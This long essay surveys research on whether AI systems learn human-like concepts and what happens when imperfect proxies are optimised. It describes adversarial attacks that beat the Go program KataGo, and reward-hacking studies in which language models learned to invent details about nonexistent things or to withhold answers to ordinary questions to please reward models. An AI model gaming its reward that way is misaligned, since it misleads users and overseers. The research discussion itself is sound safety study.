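They offer several reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations are good for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training tends to favour simple solutions. They also prove a result for an idealised learner that gives two observations similar representations when they tend to occur together. If *f(a)* and *f(b)* are the representations of observations *a* and *b*, the best solution satisfies

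*f(a)* · *f(b)* = log [P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) P(*b*))] + constant.

The left side measures similarity. The right side compares how often the two occur together with how often they would by chance. If dandelions appear in 10% of scenes, lawns in 20% and both in 6%, they occur together three times as often as chance predicts. When every event has exactly one photograph and one description, that ratio is the same in the photographs as in the descriptions, so both networks learn the same similarities.

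Real captions don't meet this condition, because a photograph can be described in many ways and each description can fit many other photographs. Writers also leave out what readers take for granted, and they can state things a photograph can't show, such as that somebody believes in freedom of speech. Huh and colleagues found that more detailed captions gave higher scores, as one would expect if missing information accounts for part of the gap.

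The most direct link with human concepts in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" is colour. The paper estimates how similar colours are in two ways, first from which colours appear near each other in photographs and then from how language models represent colour words. Both arrangements resemble CIELAB, a colour space based on human perception. Text alone can therefore produce this resemblance, but neither source is independent of human vision. People with human eyes wrote the text, and engineers design cameras to record the red, green and blue light that human eyes respond to.

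### What a perfect score would leave open

Rotating all of a network's representations by the same angle leaves every dot product unchanged, so each item keeps the same neighbours. The two models of garden beds whose latents differ by a 45-degree turn would therefore get the maximum neighbour score of 1, even though they classify different beds as wet. Neighbour scores can show whether two networks arrange the same items in the same way, but not whether the networks have the same individual variables.

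*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) gives conditions under which networks trained separately on different kinds of data provably learn the same representations, up to a rotation. Roughly, both kinds of data must depict the same world, and the examples that training treats as belonging together must come from the same related states of that world. The paper suggests that language models match vision models only partly because their training doesn't fully meet these conditions. It reports that a text network with 109 million parameters, trained under conditions closer to these, matched vision models better than language models 660 times its size did.

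If two networks' representations were the same except for a rotation, someone with enough captioned pictures could translate whole representations from one network to the other. That would be very useful, but it would not by itself let anyone identify a single number in either network that stands for moisture.

### Closer neighbours and fairer baselines

Agreement about neighbours is also a weak form of agreement. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) ranks standards of agreement from strong to weak. It places the convergence proposed in the Platonic hypothesis at the top and the evidence for that convergence near the bottom.

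*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some of the stronger evidence of similarity between networks came from how researchers measured it. Measures that compare all the items at once tend to give higher scores to networks with more internal numbers per item, even when the networks have nothing in common. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. For networks with 24 and 32 layers, that is the best of 768 comparisons, so deeper networks have more chances to match by luck.

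The correction is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer match their pictures, repeat the comparison many times, and count only similarity above what the shuffled data produce. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this reduced the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models from 0.86 to 0.45 when similarity was measured by centred kernel alignment, a common global measure. When similarity was measured by the overlap between neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The networks increasingly agreed about which things are near each other, but not about how far apart they are. A metro map similarly shows which stations are next to each other but gets the distances wrong.

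Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, also questioned the evidence from nearest neighbours. A set of only 1,024 pictures may contain few other cars to match with a photograph of a car, so the vision network and the language model pick the same ones. With millions of pictures, the vision network can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same model of car, so their choices differ even though both are sensible.

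When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, the overlap between vision and language models' ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision networks, and pairs of language models, kept scores of 0.35 to 0.62 in similarly enlarged collections, so enlarging the collection doesn't reduce overlap this much in every comparison. When the researchers compared the nearest 1% of items instead, so that the list of neighbours grew with the collection, the agreement between vision and language held steady.

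They suggest that the two kinds of network share broad categories but organise the details differently. In a further test on a standard set of labelled photographs, longer captions improved the match up to a length of 100 to 250 words, but added little beyond that. Missing detail in the captions is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap.

This is a serious objection to the Platonic hypothesis, because networks with a single shared representation would have to match in the details. It does less damage to the natural abstraction hypothesis, which only claims that minds share low-dimensional summaries, such as broad categories. But the details matter when someone relies on a concept in unusual cases. Two networks that both group dogs with dogs may still differ in whether they group a wolf-like hybrid with dogs or with wolves.

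### Whether newer models still follow the trend

Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models, many of them newer than those in the 2024 study. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, a line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' match with vision less accurately than guessing their average match every time. On two tests closer to predicting ordinary text, the old trend partly continued.

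In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) argue in reply that this result arose because the Wikipedia captions are short and noisy. They compared 21 language models with a recent vision network, using several sets of captions. The table gives the correlation between a language model's score on a general knowledge test and how closely it matches the vision network.

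| Captions | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Short captions written by a machine | 0.26 |
| Wikipedia captions | 0.46 |
| Long, careful captions written by people | 0.66 |
| The same, cut to a tenth of their length | 0.59 |

The trend held when the captions were shortened, so their quality seems to matter more than their length. A test of scientific knowledge gave a similar result (0.73), but skill at mathematics had no significant correlation with the match. This makes sense if the shared structure concerns what the world contains, because knowing about animals helps with both pictures and text, while knowing long division is little help with pictures.

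Herbst and colleagues found scores above 0.3 with good captions, twice the 2024 figure. Two networks of the same kind score about 0.5. The researchers used collections of 1,024 pairs, so they didn't address the objection about fine detail. The two studies are compatible. Better language models seem to share more of the broad structure with vision networks, but nobody has shown that they share the fine structure.

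### People chose the data

Human selection of the training data could explain much of the agreement more simply than a common reality does. People took the photographs, wrote the captions and put both on the internet. They tend to photograph things like a fox, whereas a wildlife camera that fired at random would record mostly empty undergrowth. Two networks trained on material that people selected with human concepts in mind could both learn those concepts even if nothing in the world singled them out. Koepke and colleagues say they would expect overlapping internet data to produce agreement about broad categories. Huh and colleagues note that researchers often try to build systems that resemble people, which could also produce convergence.

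The small text network that outperformed far larger ones shows that the training method matters too, so overlapping data can't be the full explanation. But the networks in these studies, including that one, learned from pictures or text that people had made, so the studies can't separate the explanations. That would require training a network on data that no person had selected, such as random footage from a forest, and checking whether it formed the same categories.

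Convergence on the same concepts is supposed to hold for many different kinds of mind, and networks trained on human data provide little evidence about minds that weren't. For systems that do learn from human data, it makes no practical difference whether they got a concept from the world or from us, as long as they have it. The source may matter later if such a system goes on to learn mostly from its own experience.

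### Which is the odd one out?

Two networks could agree with each other and both differ from people. To compare models' object concepts directly with people's, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, used a task from psychology in which participants pick the odd one out of three objects, such as a dog, a cat and a lorry. They collected 4.7 million choices about 1,854 objects from language models and from multimodal models, which also take images.

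These objects form about a billion possible triplets, so nearly all of them remain untested. The researchers filled the gap by fitting a model in which 66 numbers describe each object. In the usual version of this method, the similarity of two objects is the dot product of their numbers, and the chance that *k* is the odd one out is

exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) / [exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) + exp(*s*ᵢₖ) + exp(*s*ⱼₖ)],

where *s*ᵢⱼ is the similarity of *i* and *j*. If the similarity is 3 for the dog and the cat and 1 for each other pair, the lorry is the odd one out about 79% of the time.

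Du and colleagues found that the 66 dimensions were mostly easy to interpret and grouped objects much as people do. The fitted numbers also matched patterns of activity in brain regions that respond to bodies, faces and places. Du and colleagues conclude that the models' concepts have fundamental similarities to human concepts but are not identical to them.

*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) tested how well concepts extracted from language models predict which of three items people will choose as the odd one out. Because people often disagree, the study puts the best achievable accuracy at 67.67%, compared with 33% for guessing. The extracted concepts predicted human choices fairly well but stayed below that ceiling. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that vision models and language models share some of the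 subtle distinctions that people make.

These are good results for human-compatibility, at least for everyday objects. One weakness is that the test can only find human concepts. Every object on the list has an English name, so the test would miss any way a model divides the world for which people have no word. Another is that a model trained on enough text can learn which answers people would give without otherwise sorting the objects that way. Its choices would then show that it knows human concepts, which is still valuable, but not that it shares them.

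### Smells and movements

People's concepts contain more than similarity. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked four models to rate about 4,400 words on scales that people had already used. Some scales were general, such as how exciting a word is. Others concerned the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it, or movement, such as how much they use their torso.

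The researchers then tested whether a model agreed with an individual person as well as another person did. The table shows the number of scales on which they found no evidence that the model did worse.

| Model | General scales (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4 and Gemini had learned from images as well as text, and models with visual training matched people more closely on the scales related to vision. This fits Wentworth's view that minds with different senses can converge once they are capable enough, but it also fits Harwood's view that concepts depend heavily on the senses. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of images, because the models differ in other ways too.

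For the excitement scale, the researchers asked the models how exciting "human beings think" each word is, so a good score shows that a model can predict human ratings. A poor score on torso movements may mean only that people seldom write about what their torsos do. All four models are several generations old, so the gap is probably a different size in current models.

### Broad categories without good examples

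In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) examined the internal representations of more than 40 language models, with up to 72 billion parameters, to find out how they organise concepts. Their data came from classic psychology studies, including Rosch's, and covered 1,049 items in 34 categories, with ratings of how typical each item is. People consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin, for instance. These differences matter for learning because people generalise more readily from typical examples.

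For each model, the researchers used a clustering program to sort the items by their representations into as many groups as there were human categories. They then compared these groups with the human ones on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The models averaged about 0.45 using their input representations and about 0.55 using their best internal layer. Recovering the broad categories from text doesn't require a large or recent model. BERT-large, an early model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, which matched or beat models a hundred times its size. Even older methods that give each word a single fixed list of numbers came close to the best results of modern models.

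The models captured differences in typicality within a category less well. For most models, the correlation between how close an item's representation was to its category's and how typical people rated the item was below 0.2. By this measure, a model may group robins and penguins under *bird* without representing the robin as the better example.

I would be careful with the typicality figures because they come from the input representations, before the model has processed the word in any context, and a model could work out typicality later. Distance between two lists of numbers may also be the wrong measure, since a person asked for a typical bird thinks about birds, not about how far apart two words are. Some models can predict human ratings of words quite well when asked, so I expect asking them directly about typicality to work better than measuring these distances.

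Shani and colleagues draw a larger conclusion, that the models compress aggressively while people keep concepts that are inefficient but rich in meaning. They score a set of categories by adding its complexity to β times its spread, where

spread = average squared distance between an item's representation and its category's centre,

and lower scores are better. But the spread depends on the model's own representations, and the clustering program picks groups precisely to keep that spread small. Human categories start at a disadvantage, much as one tailor's suits would if a rival's customers had to model them. Zaslavsky and colleagues, who measured colours by how different they look to people, found human colour vocabularies close to optimal. Whether human concepts look wasteful depends heavily on whose idea of similarity does the measuring.

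Outsiders can't repeat these tests on the strongest commercial models, because the developers don't publish the models' internal representations. The evidence about internal structure therefore comes from open models, most of which are much less capable.

### Whether a network has one list of concepts

So far the comparisons have treated a representation as a whole. Someone who wants to point to a concept inside a network needs a part that stands for it, and single numbers inside language models usually respond to many unrelated things. A popular remedy is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each internal state as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary of features. Researchers train it to reconstruct the state *h* while using the features sparingly, for example by minimising

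‖*h* − reconstruction‖² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths).

Many features are easy to interpret. For example, one may activate on text about the Golden Gate Bridge and another on French text. If every good dictionary contained the same features, those features would be strong candidates for the network's own concepts.

Separately trained sparse autoencoders don't seem to learn the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on one part of the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting point. The autoencoders shared only about 30% of their features.

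Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, moved features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some could replace similar features already there, but others improved the reconstruction by adding information the smaller dictionary had missed. But the larger dictionary wasn't made of basic units. When they trained another autoencoder on the features themselves, a feature for Einstein broke down into parts for *scientist*, *Germany* and *famous person*.

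The sparsity penalty helps to explain this. Suppose a network represents *blue* and *square* as two perpendicular directions, each of length 1. Describing a blue square with both features incurs a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature for *blue square*, pointing halfway between the two directions, gives the same description with a penalty of √2, or about 1.41. Training a dictionary with spare features will therefore tend to produce combined features, even if the network itself represents colour and shape separately.

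Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested whether features match concepts known in advance. They generated about 380,000 sentences from a fixed grammar and labelled each for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They then looked for these concepts in two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

Most autoencoder features tracked only one of the labelled concepts, but each concept was spread over many features. It generally took about ten features to recover as much about a concept as the features could provide. A probe trained with labels did better than the autoencoders unless two concepts almost always occurred together in the training data. Labels therefore still help when researchers know which concept they want.

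Strengthening the best feature for a concept often changed several concepts, including ones the feature didn't seem to represent. This happened even though features barely interfered with one another's effects. A feature can therefore be an excellent sign of a concept, such as past tense, but a poor way to control it.

These results may be due to the methods used. A network could have definite concepts that sparse autoencoders split arbitrarily, and the grammar in Mueller and colleagues' experiment was artificial. But there may also be no single list of concepts to find. *Animal*, *dog* and *Dalmatian* are all good concepts, and which of them belong in a dictionary depends on its size and intended use.

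### Orbits without forces

A match between representations is hard to interpret when nobody knows what the right concept is, but in physics we often do know. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on simulated planetary orbits to predict a planet's next positions from its past ones. Its predictions explained more than 99.9% of the variation in new orbits.

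The researchers wanted to know whether it had learned Newton's law of gravity, under which the force between bodies with masses *m*₁ and *m*₂ at a distance *r* is

*F* = *G* *m*₁ *m*₂ / *r*².

Researchers took a network trained to predict orbits and briefly trained it further to output the force on a planet. If the network already computed something like the force to predict orbits, it should have learned this task quickly and applied it correctly to new cases. Its predicted forces were inaccurate. A program that searched for a formula to fit them found complicated expressions that made no physical sense, and a different one for each sample of solar systems. The same search recovered Newton's law from the forces predicted by a comparison model that had access to the true state of each system.

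The researchers gave three large language models orbits and some of the forces, then asked for the remaining forces. The models did no better. All three can recite Newton's law, so being able to state a concept didn't mean they used it here.

Predicting orbits doesn't require forces. In 1609, Johannes Kepler reported that planets move in ellipses, sweeping out equal areas in equal times, decades before Newton's *Principia* appeared in 1687. Anyone who can fit an ellipse to a planet's past positions can continue the orbit. Force and the shape of the ellipse are both latent variables that explain the data, so we can't tell from good predictions alone which one a system uses.

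There is also a sense in which the network's predictions contain the missing information. From three positions in a row, *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃, at equal intervals *Δt*, anybody can estimate the acceleration as

(*x*₃ − 2*x*₂ + *x*₁) / *Δt*²,

and the force is the mass times the acceleration. What the experiment tests is whether the network has this in a form that it readily uses for a new task. For somebody hoping to build on the network's concepts, that is the more useful thing to know.

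Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, showed that the result depends on how researchers build and train the network. When they had it predict positions as continuous quantities and added noise to its training data, it learned to fit ellipses. When they also restricted its input to the most recent positions, which are too few to fit an ellipse reliably, it formed representations of Newtonian forces. Transformers can therefore learn the concept, despite the failure in the earlier experiment. Together, the experiments show that a network can make excellent predictions with Newton's concept, Kepler's, or neither, and that researchers' design choices influence which. In this case, the researchers knew which concept to encourage because Newton had already found it.

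Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern with the board game Othello. They trained networks to predict legal moves and then to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong, yet many of them allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. The networks had kept the distinctions their training rewarded and blurred others, which would matter to someone who wanted to know who was winning but not to someone who only wanted a list of legal moves.

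### Surrounded stones in Go

In Go, players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. A group of connected stones is captured when no empty point remains next to it, and players call a group alive if the opponent can't capture it. The rules fix what *alive* means, so no equally good alternative conflicts with the human concept.

KataGo is a program that learned Go mostly by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program only to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The attacker was a bad Go player by ordinary standards, but it won by making a small living group, letting KataGo surround it, and then surrounding KataGo's ring of stones. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save those stones.

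People could use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play. The trained attacker also beat two other strong programs, but only in a few per cent of games. Giving KataGo more time to look ahead made the attack less successful but didn't stop it.

KataGo must judge life and death very accurately in ordinary positions, since it can beat professionals. It could still be wrong about large rings of stones because it learned from self-play. Both players in its training games were versions of the same program, so neither had learned to exploit the mistake, and such positions rarely came up. The training data therefore contained little to distinguish *alive* from a concept that matches it everywhere except around a large ring.

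In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. Each stopped some earlier attacks, so the researchers trained a new attacker against each defended program.

| Defence | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|
| Adding positions with such rings to the training data | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of training against new attackers | 81% |
| Replacing the usual kind of network with a vision transformer | 78% |

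Most of the reliable attacks were new versions of the same trick. The programs seem to have learned to recognise the particular rings they had been shown, without learning what made a ring capturable.

KataGo reliably miscalculates whether ring-shaped groups are alive, so its working concept of *alive* leaves them out, whatever the cause of the mistake. To judge a ring, a network has to combine information from all the way round it without counting the same empty points twice. KataGo's network passes information between neighbouring points step by step, which could plausibly explain the mistake, but the vision transformer had the same weakness even though it can compare distant points directly.

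A determined opponent could probably find positions that fool any human player, so it would also be unfair to demand a system with no weaknesses. But this failure is different because an ordinary club player can see that the ring is being surrounded. KataGo makes mistakes in different positions than people do, so its record against people did not reveal them. None of the three defences in the 2024 study removed the weakness, even though the researchers knew exactly what it was and could use the rules of Go to label as many examples as they liked.

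## What happens to a near match under optimisation or a change of world model

The rings of stones that beat KataGo rarely came up until researchers trained a program to look for them. A system can also run into its own mistakes without an opponent. If a machine searches through a huge number of plans for the one that best fits its concept of a good garden, the plan it picks may be excellent, or it may be one that the machine badly overrates.

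### Choosing the highest score

Let *V* be the true value of a plan to the gardener, and let the machine's score for the plan be

*U* = *V* + *X*,

where *X* is an error that has nothing to do with the value. Suppose that *V* and *X* both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A plan that scores 6 is then usually both good and lucky. Since value and error vary equally, each supplies half of the score on average:

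E[*V* | *U* = *u*] = *u*/2.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule that, for normal distributions, the share of a high score that reflects real value is the variance of the value divided by the combined variance of value and error. If the error had a third of the variance of the value, three-quarters of the score would be real.

If the machine picks the best of 1,000 random plans, we should expect a score of about 4.6 and a true value of about 2.3. With a million plans, the figures rise to 6.9 and 3.4. The gardener gets only half the value indicated by the score, but a longer search still helps her.

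Some errors do no harm. If the machine rates every plan three points too high, it still ranks them in the right order. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses this case to show that an imperfect proxy need not lead to a decline. Which plans have the errors matters much more than the average size of the errors.

### When large errors are common

The gardener's gain depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. In a normal distribution this happens extremely fast, but in a heavy-tailed distribution, common examples of which are wealth and stock-market returns, the chance of exceeding *x* falls more slowly than any exponential function of *x*.

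Suppose the machine keeps every plan that scores above some threshold and picks one of them at random. The table compares the normally distributed error with a heavy-tailed one whose chance of exceeding *x* is 1/*x*³ for any *x* above 1. In both cases, the true values are normally distributed with a mean of 0.

| Threshold for the score | Average true value, normal error | Average true value, heavy-tailed error |
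|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.03 |

With the heavy-tailed error, about one plan in 1,000 has an error above 10, while fewer than one in 10²³ has a true value above 10. Almost every plan that scores above 10 therefore does so because of its error, and its true value is close to that of a plan chosen at random.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the gain vanishes in this way as the threshold rises if the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the value. If the independent error instead has a light enough tail, and the value has no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit.

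They also examine a common safeguard. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a language model to get high scores from a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. To keep the language model's behaviour fairly ordinary, developers usually also penalise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model and the one they started with.

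This penalty can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the error is the one in the table, and a language model behaves as before 99.9% of the time but otherwise gives answers that score above 10,000. Its average score rises by about 15, but the divergence is only about 0.03 bits and the true value of its answers hardly changes.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light tails. They searched for text that one of these models, Starling 7B-alpha, would score very highly, and found no extreme scores. A language model that used their highest-scoring text in 1% of its outputs would raise its average score by only 0.03 points, while adding about 19 bits of divergence.

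Light tails are not enough if the errors depend on the true value. Suppose that plans with true values between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and that all other plans have no error. A plan that scores above 10 is then far more likely to be an average plan with an error above 9 than a plan with a true value above 10, because errors that large are far more common than values that high. However high the machine sets the threshold, nearly all the plans it selects will have true values of at most 1.

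### Leaving something out

A concept can also be wrong because it omits something people care about. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe the world by a list of attributes and prove, under five assumptions, that optimising any incomplete list can do unlimited damage.

- People prefer more of every attribute, and their utility changes continuously.
- The attributes compete for limited resources, so people can't increase all of them for ever.
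- The proxy rewards more of each attribute it mentions, but leaves out at least one.
- The machine keeps going until the proxy is as high as it can be, or rises without limit.
- For any level of utility, the possible states that reach it form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.

Under these assumptions, if an attribute that the proxy omits can fall far enough, the machine eventually reduces the person's utility to any given level, however low. This is true whichever attributes the proxy includes and whatever method the machine uses.

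For example, let *a* be the tidiness of the garden and *b* the quality of its soil. A little more of one costs a little of the other, so that *a* + *b* can't exceed 2. The gardener's utility is

2 − e^(−*a*) − e^(−*b*),

so each extra unit of either attribute is worth less than the one before. Her machine cares only about tidiness and uses weedkiller that slowly ruins the soil.

| Tidiness | Soil quality | Gardener's utility |
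|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.86 |
| 3 | −1 | −0.77 |
| 5 | −3 | −18.1 |

The first unit of tidying is a real improvement, which is why a short trial wouldn't reveal the problem.

The harm depends on how far the soil can deteriorate. If its quality could never fall below 0.5, the machine would stop at a utility of 1.17, which is worse than the best possible garden but better than the one it started with. The result also doesn't apply if better soil makes the garden tidier, because the two attributes then don't compete. Omitting something from an instruction often does little harm for one of these reasons.

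In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information people would have to supply to make a fixed goal safe. Suppose a competent machine pursuing an arbitrary goal achieves an average value of about 0.01, on a scale where 1 is best, and people need at least 0.5. If even a very capable machine has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being able to bring about any particular outcome, their bound requires about 2.3 million bits. The number is so large because people have to identify a long list of good outcomes in case most are unattainable.

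This bound assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about any other. Concepts are useful because this is false. Someone who learns that one dandelion is harmless also learns something about millions of others. Marklund and colleagues also consider groups of outcomes that share a value, and argue that the bound can stay just as large. But their argument assumes that when one outcome in a group is out of reach, so are the others. If the groups are broad enough that a capable machine can nearly always reach some member of each, the bound in this example falls to about 2.3 bits. The theorem is therefore a much better argument against listing good outcomes one by one than against teaching a machine good concepts.

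### Reward models under pressure

Gao and colleagues measured how reward models fail. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised language models against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. One of their methods, best-of-*n*, generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, the gold score closely followed

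*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*),

where α and β depend on the proxy. This curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. If the best result came from choosing among 55 answers, it would take nearly half a million answers to lose the entire gain, assuming the formula still held that far out. Larger proxies and more training data both gave better gold scores.

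The same problem appears when developers train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024).

More recent experiments show both declines and plateaus. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a model on medical questions using rubrics, or checklists for grading answers. On a different set of medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. In a similar test on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

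In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) found that after 600 steps of training, between 41% and 66% of the gain in the proxy score was not matched by a gain in the gold score. However, the gold score plateaued and hardly fell. They think this is because training penalised the model for moving away from the original model.

They also trained two small language models, from the Qwen and Llama families, against two reward models from the same families. Both reward models predicted the gold model's preferences on new pairs of answers with 79.8% accuracy. The researchers then asked the language models ordinary factual questions and questions about things that don't exist, such as invented novels and towns.

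| Language model | Reward model | Ordinary questions left unanswered | Details invented about things that don't exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Before this training | 10% | 83% |
| Llama | Before this training | 21% | 95% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 10% | 97% |
| Llama | Qwen | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen | Llama | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Llama | 98% | 30% |

The Qwen reward model gave high scores for confident detail, so both language models learned to make things up more often than before. The Llama reward model gave high scores for appearing careful, so the language models learned to explain how to look up an answer instead of giving one. The reward models' accuracy on ordinary pairs did not show that they would fail in opposite ways.

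All these experiments use a gold model's judgment in place of people's. They can show how far a learned proxy departs from the gold model when a system optimises the proxy, but not how far the gold model departs from what people want.

### Stopping in time

The simplest reply is to optimise less. The gardener, for example, would be happy with a machine that stopped at one unit of tidiness. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however little information people supply, there can be a proxy and a level of optimisation that do better than the original behaviour. They assume that some default policies that look equally good in advance are in fact better than others.

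For this to work, somebody has to know when to stop, and the proxy score can't tell them because it keeps rising. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, offer a guide. They find that the greatest achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and *K* is the permitted divergence. This suggests increasing *K* roughly in line with log *M*. Data then buys safety very slowly. Once comparisons are the limiting factor, doubling the gain from 1,000 of them would take about a trillion, ignoring constants.

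The experiments used up to 300,000 comparisons and three sizes of reward model. For the smallest model, the square-root formula explained 99.2% of the variation and plain log *M* explained 99.0%, so it is hard to choose between them. Growth in direct proportion to *M* explained only 57.1%.

A limit on divergence also depends on errors not being heavy-tailed, since otherwise a tiny change in behaviour can exploit them. A strict enough limit would also stop powerful systems from finding solutions nobody has thought of, which people want them to do.

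Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest letting the machine work in short steps. At the start, an extra unit of tidiness is worth about seven times as much to the gardener as an extra unit of soil quality, so tidiness is a good approximation of what she wants. She can change the goal when an extra unit of each is worth the same to her. This works if the machine moves slowly compared with her ability to react, doesn't waste resources, and doesn't interfere when she changes its goal. She must also notice what is happening to the soil.

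### Several candidate concepts

A machine could keep several concepts that fit the evidence instead of committing to one. Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011 that an agent should have a pool of possible utility functions and weight each by its probability given everything the agent has observed. But *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that the weighted sum is itself a single utility function. Averaging the candidates therefore produces another proxy, which may have its own exploitable errors.

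Suppose ten candidates are equally likely. Plan A scores 100 on one of them and 0 on the other nine, while Plan B scores 8 on all ten. A machine that averages the scores will choose Plan A, 10 to 8, even though that plan is probably worthless, while a machine that judges each plan by its worst score will choose Plan B.

The cautious rule helps only if the candidates include the intended concept or something close to it. The candidates must also make different mistakes, which they may not do if they were trained similarly. Wang and colleagues cite earlier findings that reward models with the same initial training tend to make the same errors. If too many of the candidates are odd, the cautious machine may do nothing, because every plan is terrible according to at least one of them.

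Uncertainty is more useful if the machine can ask. Suppose that it can find out which candidate is right at a cost of 1 point. One time in ten it will learn that Plan A is worth 100, and otherwise it will choose Plan B, for an average of

0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 8 − 1 = 16.2.

Asking the gardener is better than choosing either plan without her input, but her answer has to distinguish between the candidates. It won't if she is wrong in the same way as one of them.

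### Errors that a search doesn't find

The most optimistic reply is that optimisation need not favour the errors in a well-learned concept. If the errors are normally distributed and independent of true value, for example, more searching always brings more true value. Kwa and colleagues speculate that researchers might build reward models whose errors are unrelated to what people care about, so that pursuing high scores doesn't reduce true value.

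Optimising for a concept succeeds only if the concept is accurate among the highest-scoring cases, and good average accuracy doesn't establish that. A classifier that is right about 99.9% of a million plans could still be wrong about all of the thousand it scores highest. Kwa and colleagues suspect that real reward models' errors are related to the true value of the outputs they score. This would explain why Gao and colleagues saw true reward decline under optimisation, even though the reward models tested since then seem to have light tails.

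The natural abstraction hypothesis gives some support to the optimistic view. If *healthy plant* corresponds to a real cluster of properties, making a plant healthier may be an easier way to raise its score than finding a strange object that the classifier wrongly scores as healthy. This argument is weaker when the search is powerful enough to reach very strange objects. It is also weaker for concepts such as *helpful*, because an answer that only appears helpful may be much easier to produce than one that is.

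### Carrying a goal into a new model

A machine's definition of a concept can also stop working when the machine learns more about the world. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent whose goal is defined in terms of its model of the world. For example, a designer who wants the agent to keep a room at a certain temperature might define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms aren't basic objects, it needs a way to work out what the goal means in the new model.

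De Blanc's four-step procedure translates the new model into the old one. Both models have a finite number of hidden states, and they share the same possible actions and observations.

1. Choose a mapping φ that gives, for each state in the new model, a probability for each state in the old one. Choose a second mapping in the other direction.
2. Check the actions. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting an action's result there, and translating the result back should give roughly what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold when starting from the old model.
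3. Check the observations. Corresponding states should lead the agent to expect the same observations.
4. Add up the mismatches, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, and adjust both mappings to make the total as small as possible.

If *U* is the old utility function, the utility of a new state *s* is the average of *U* over the old states that φ assigns to *s*.

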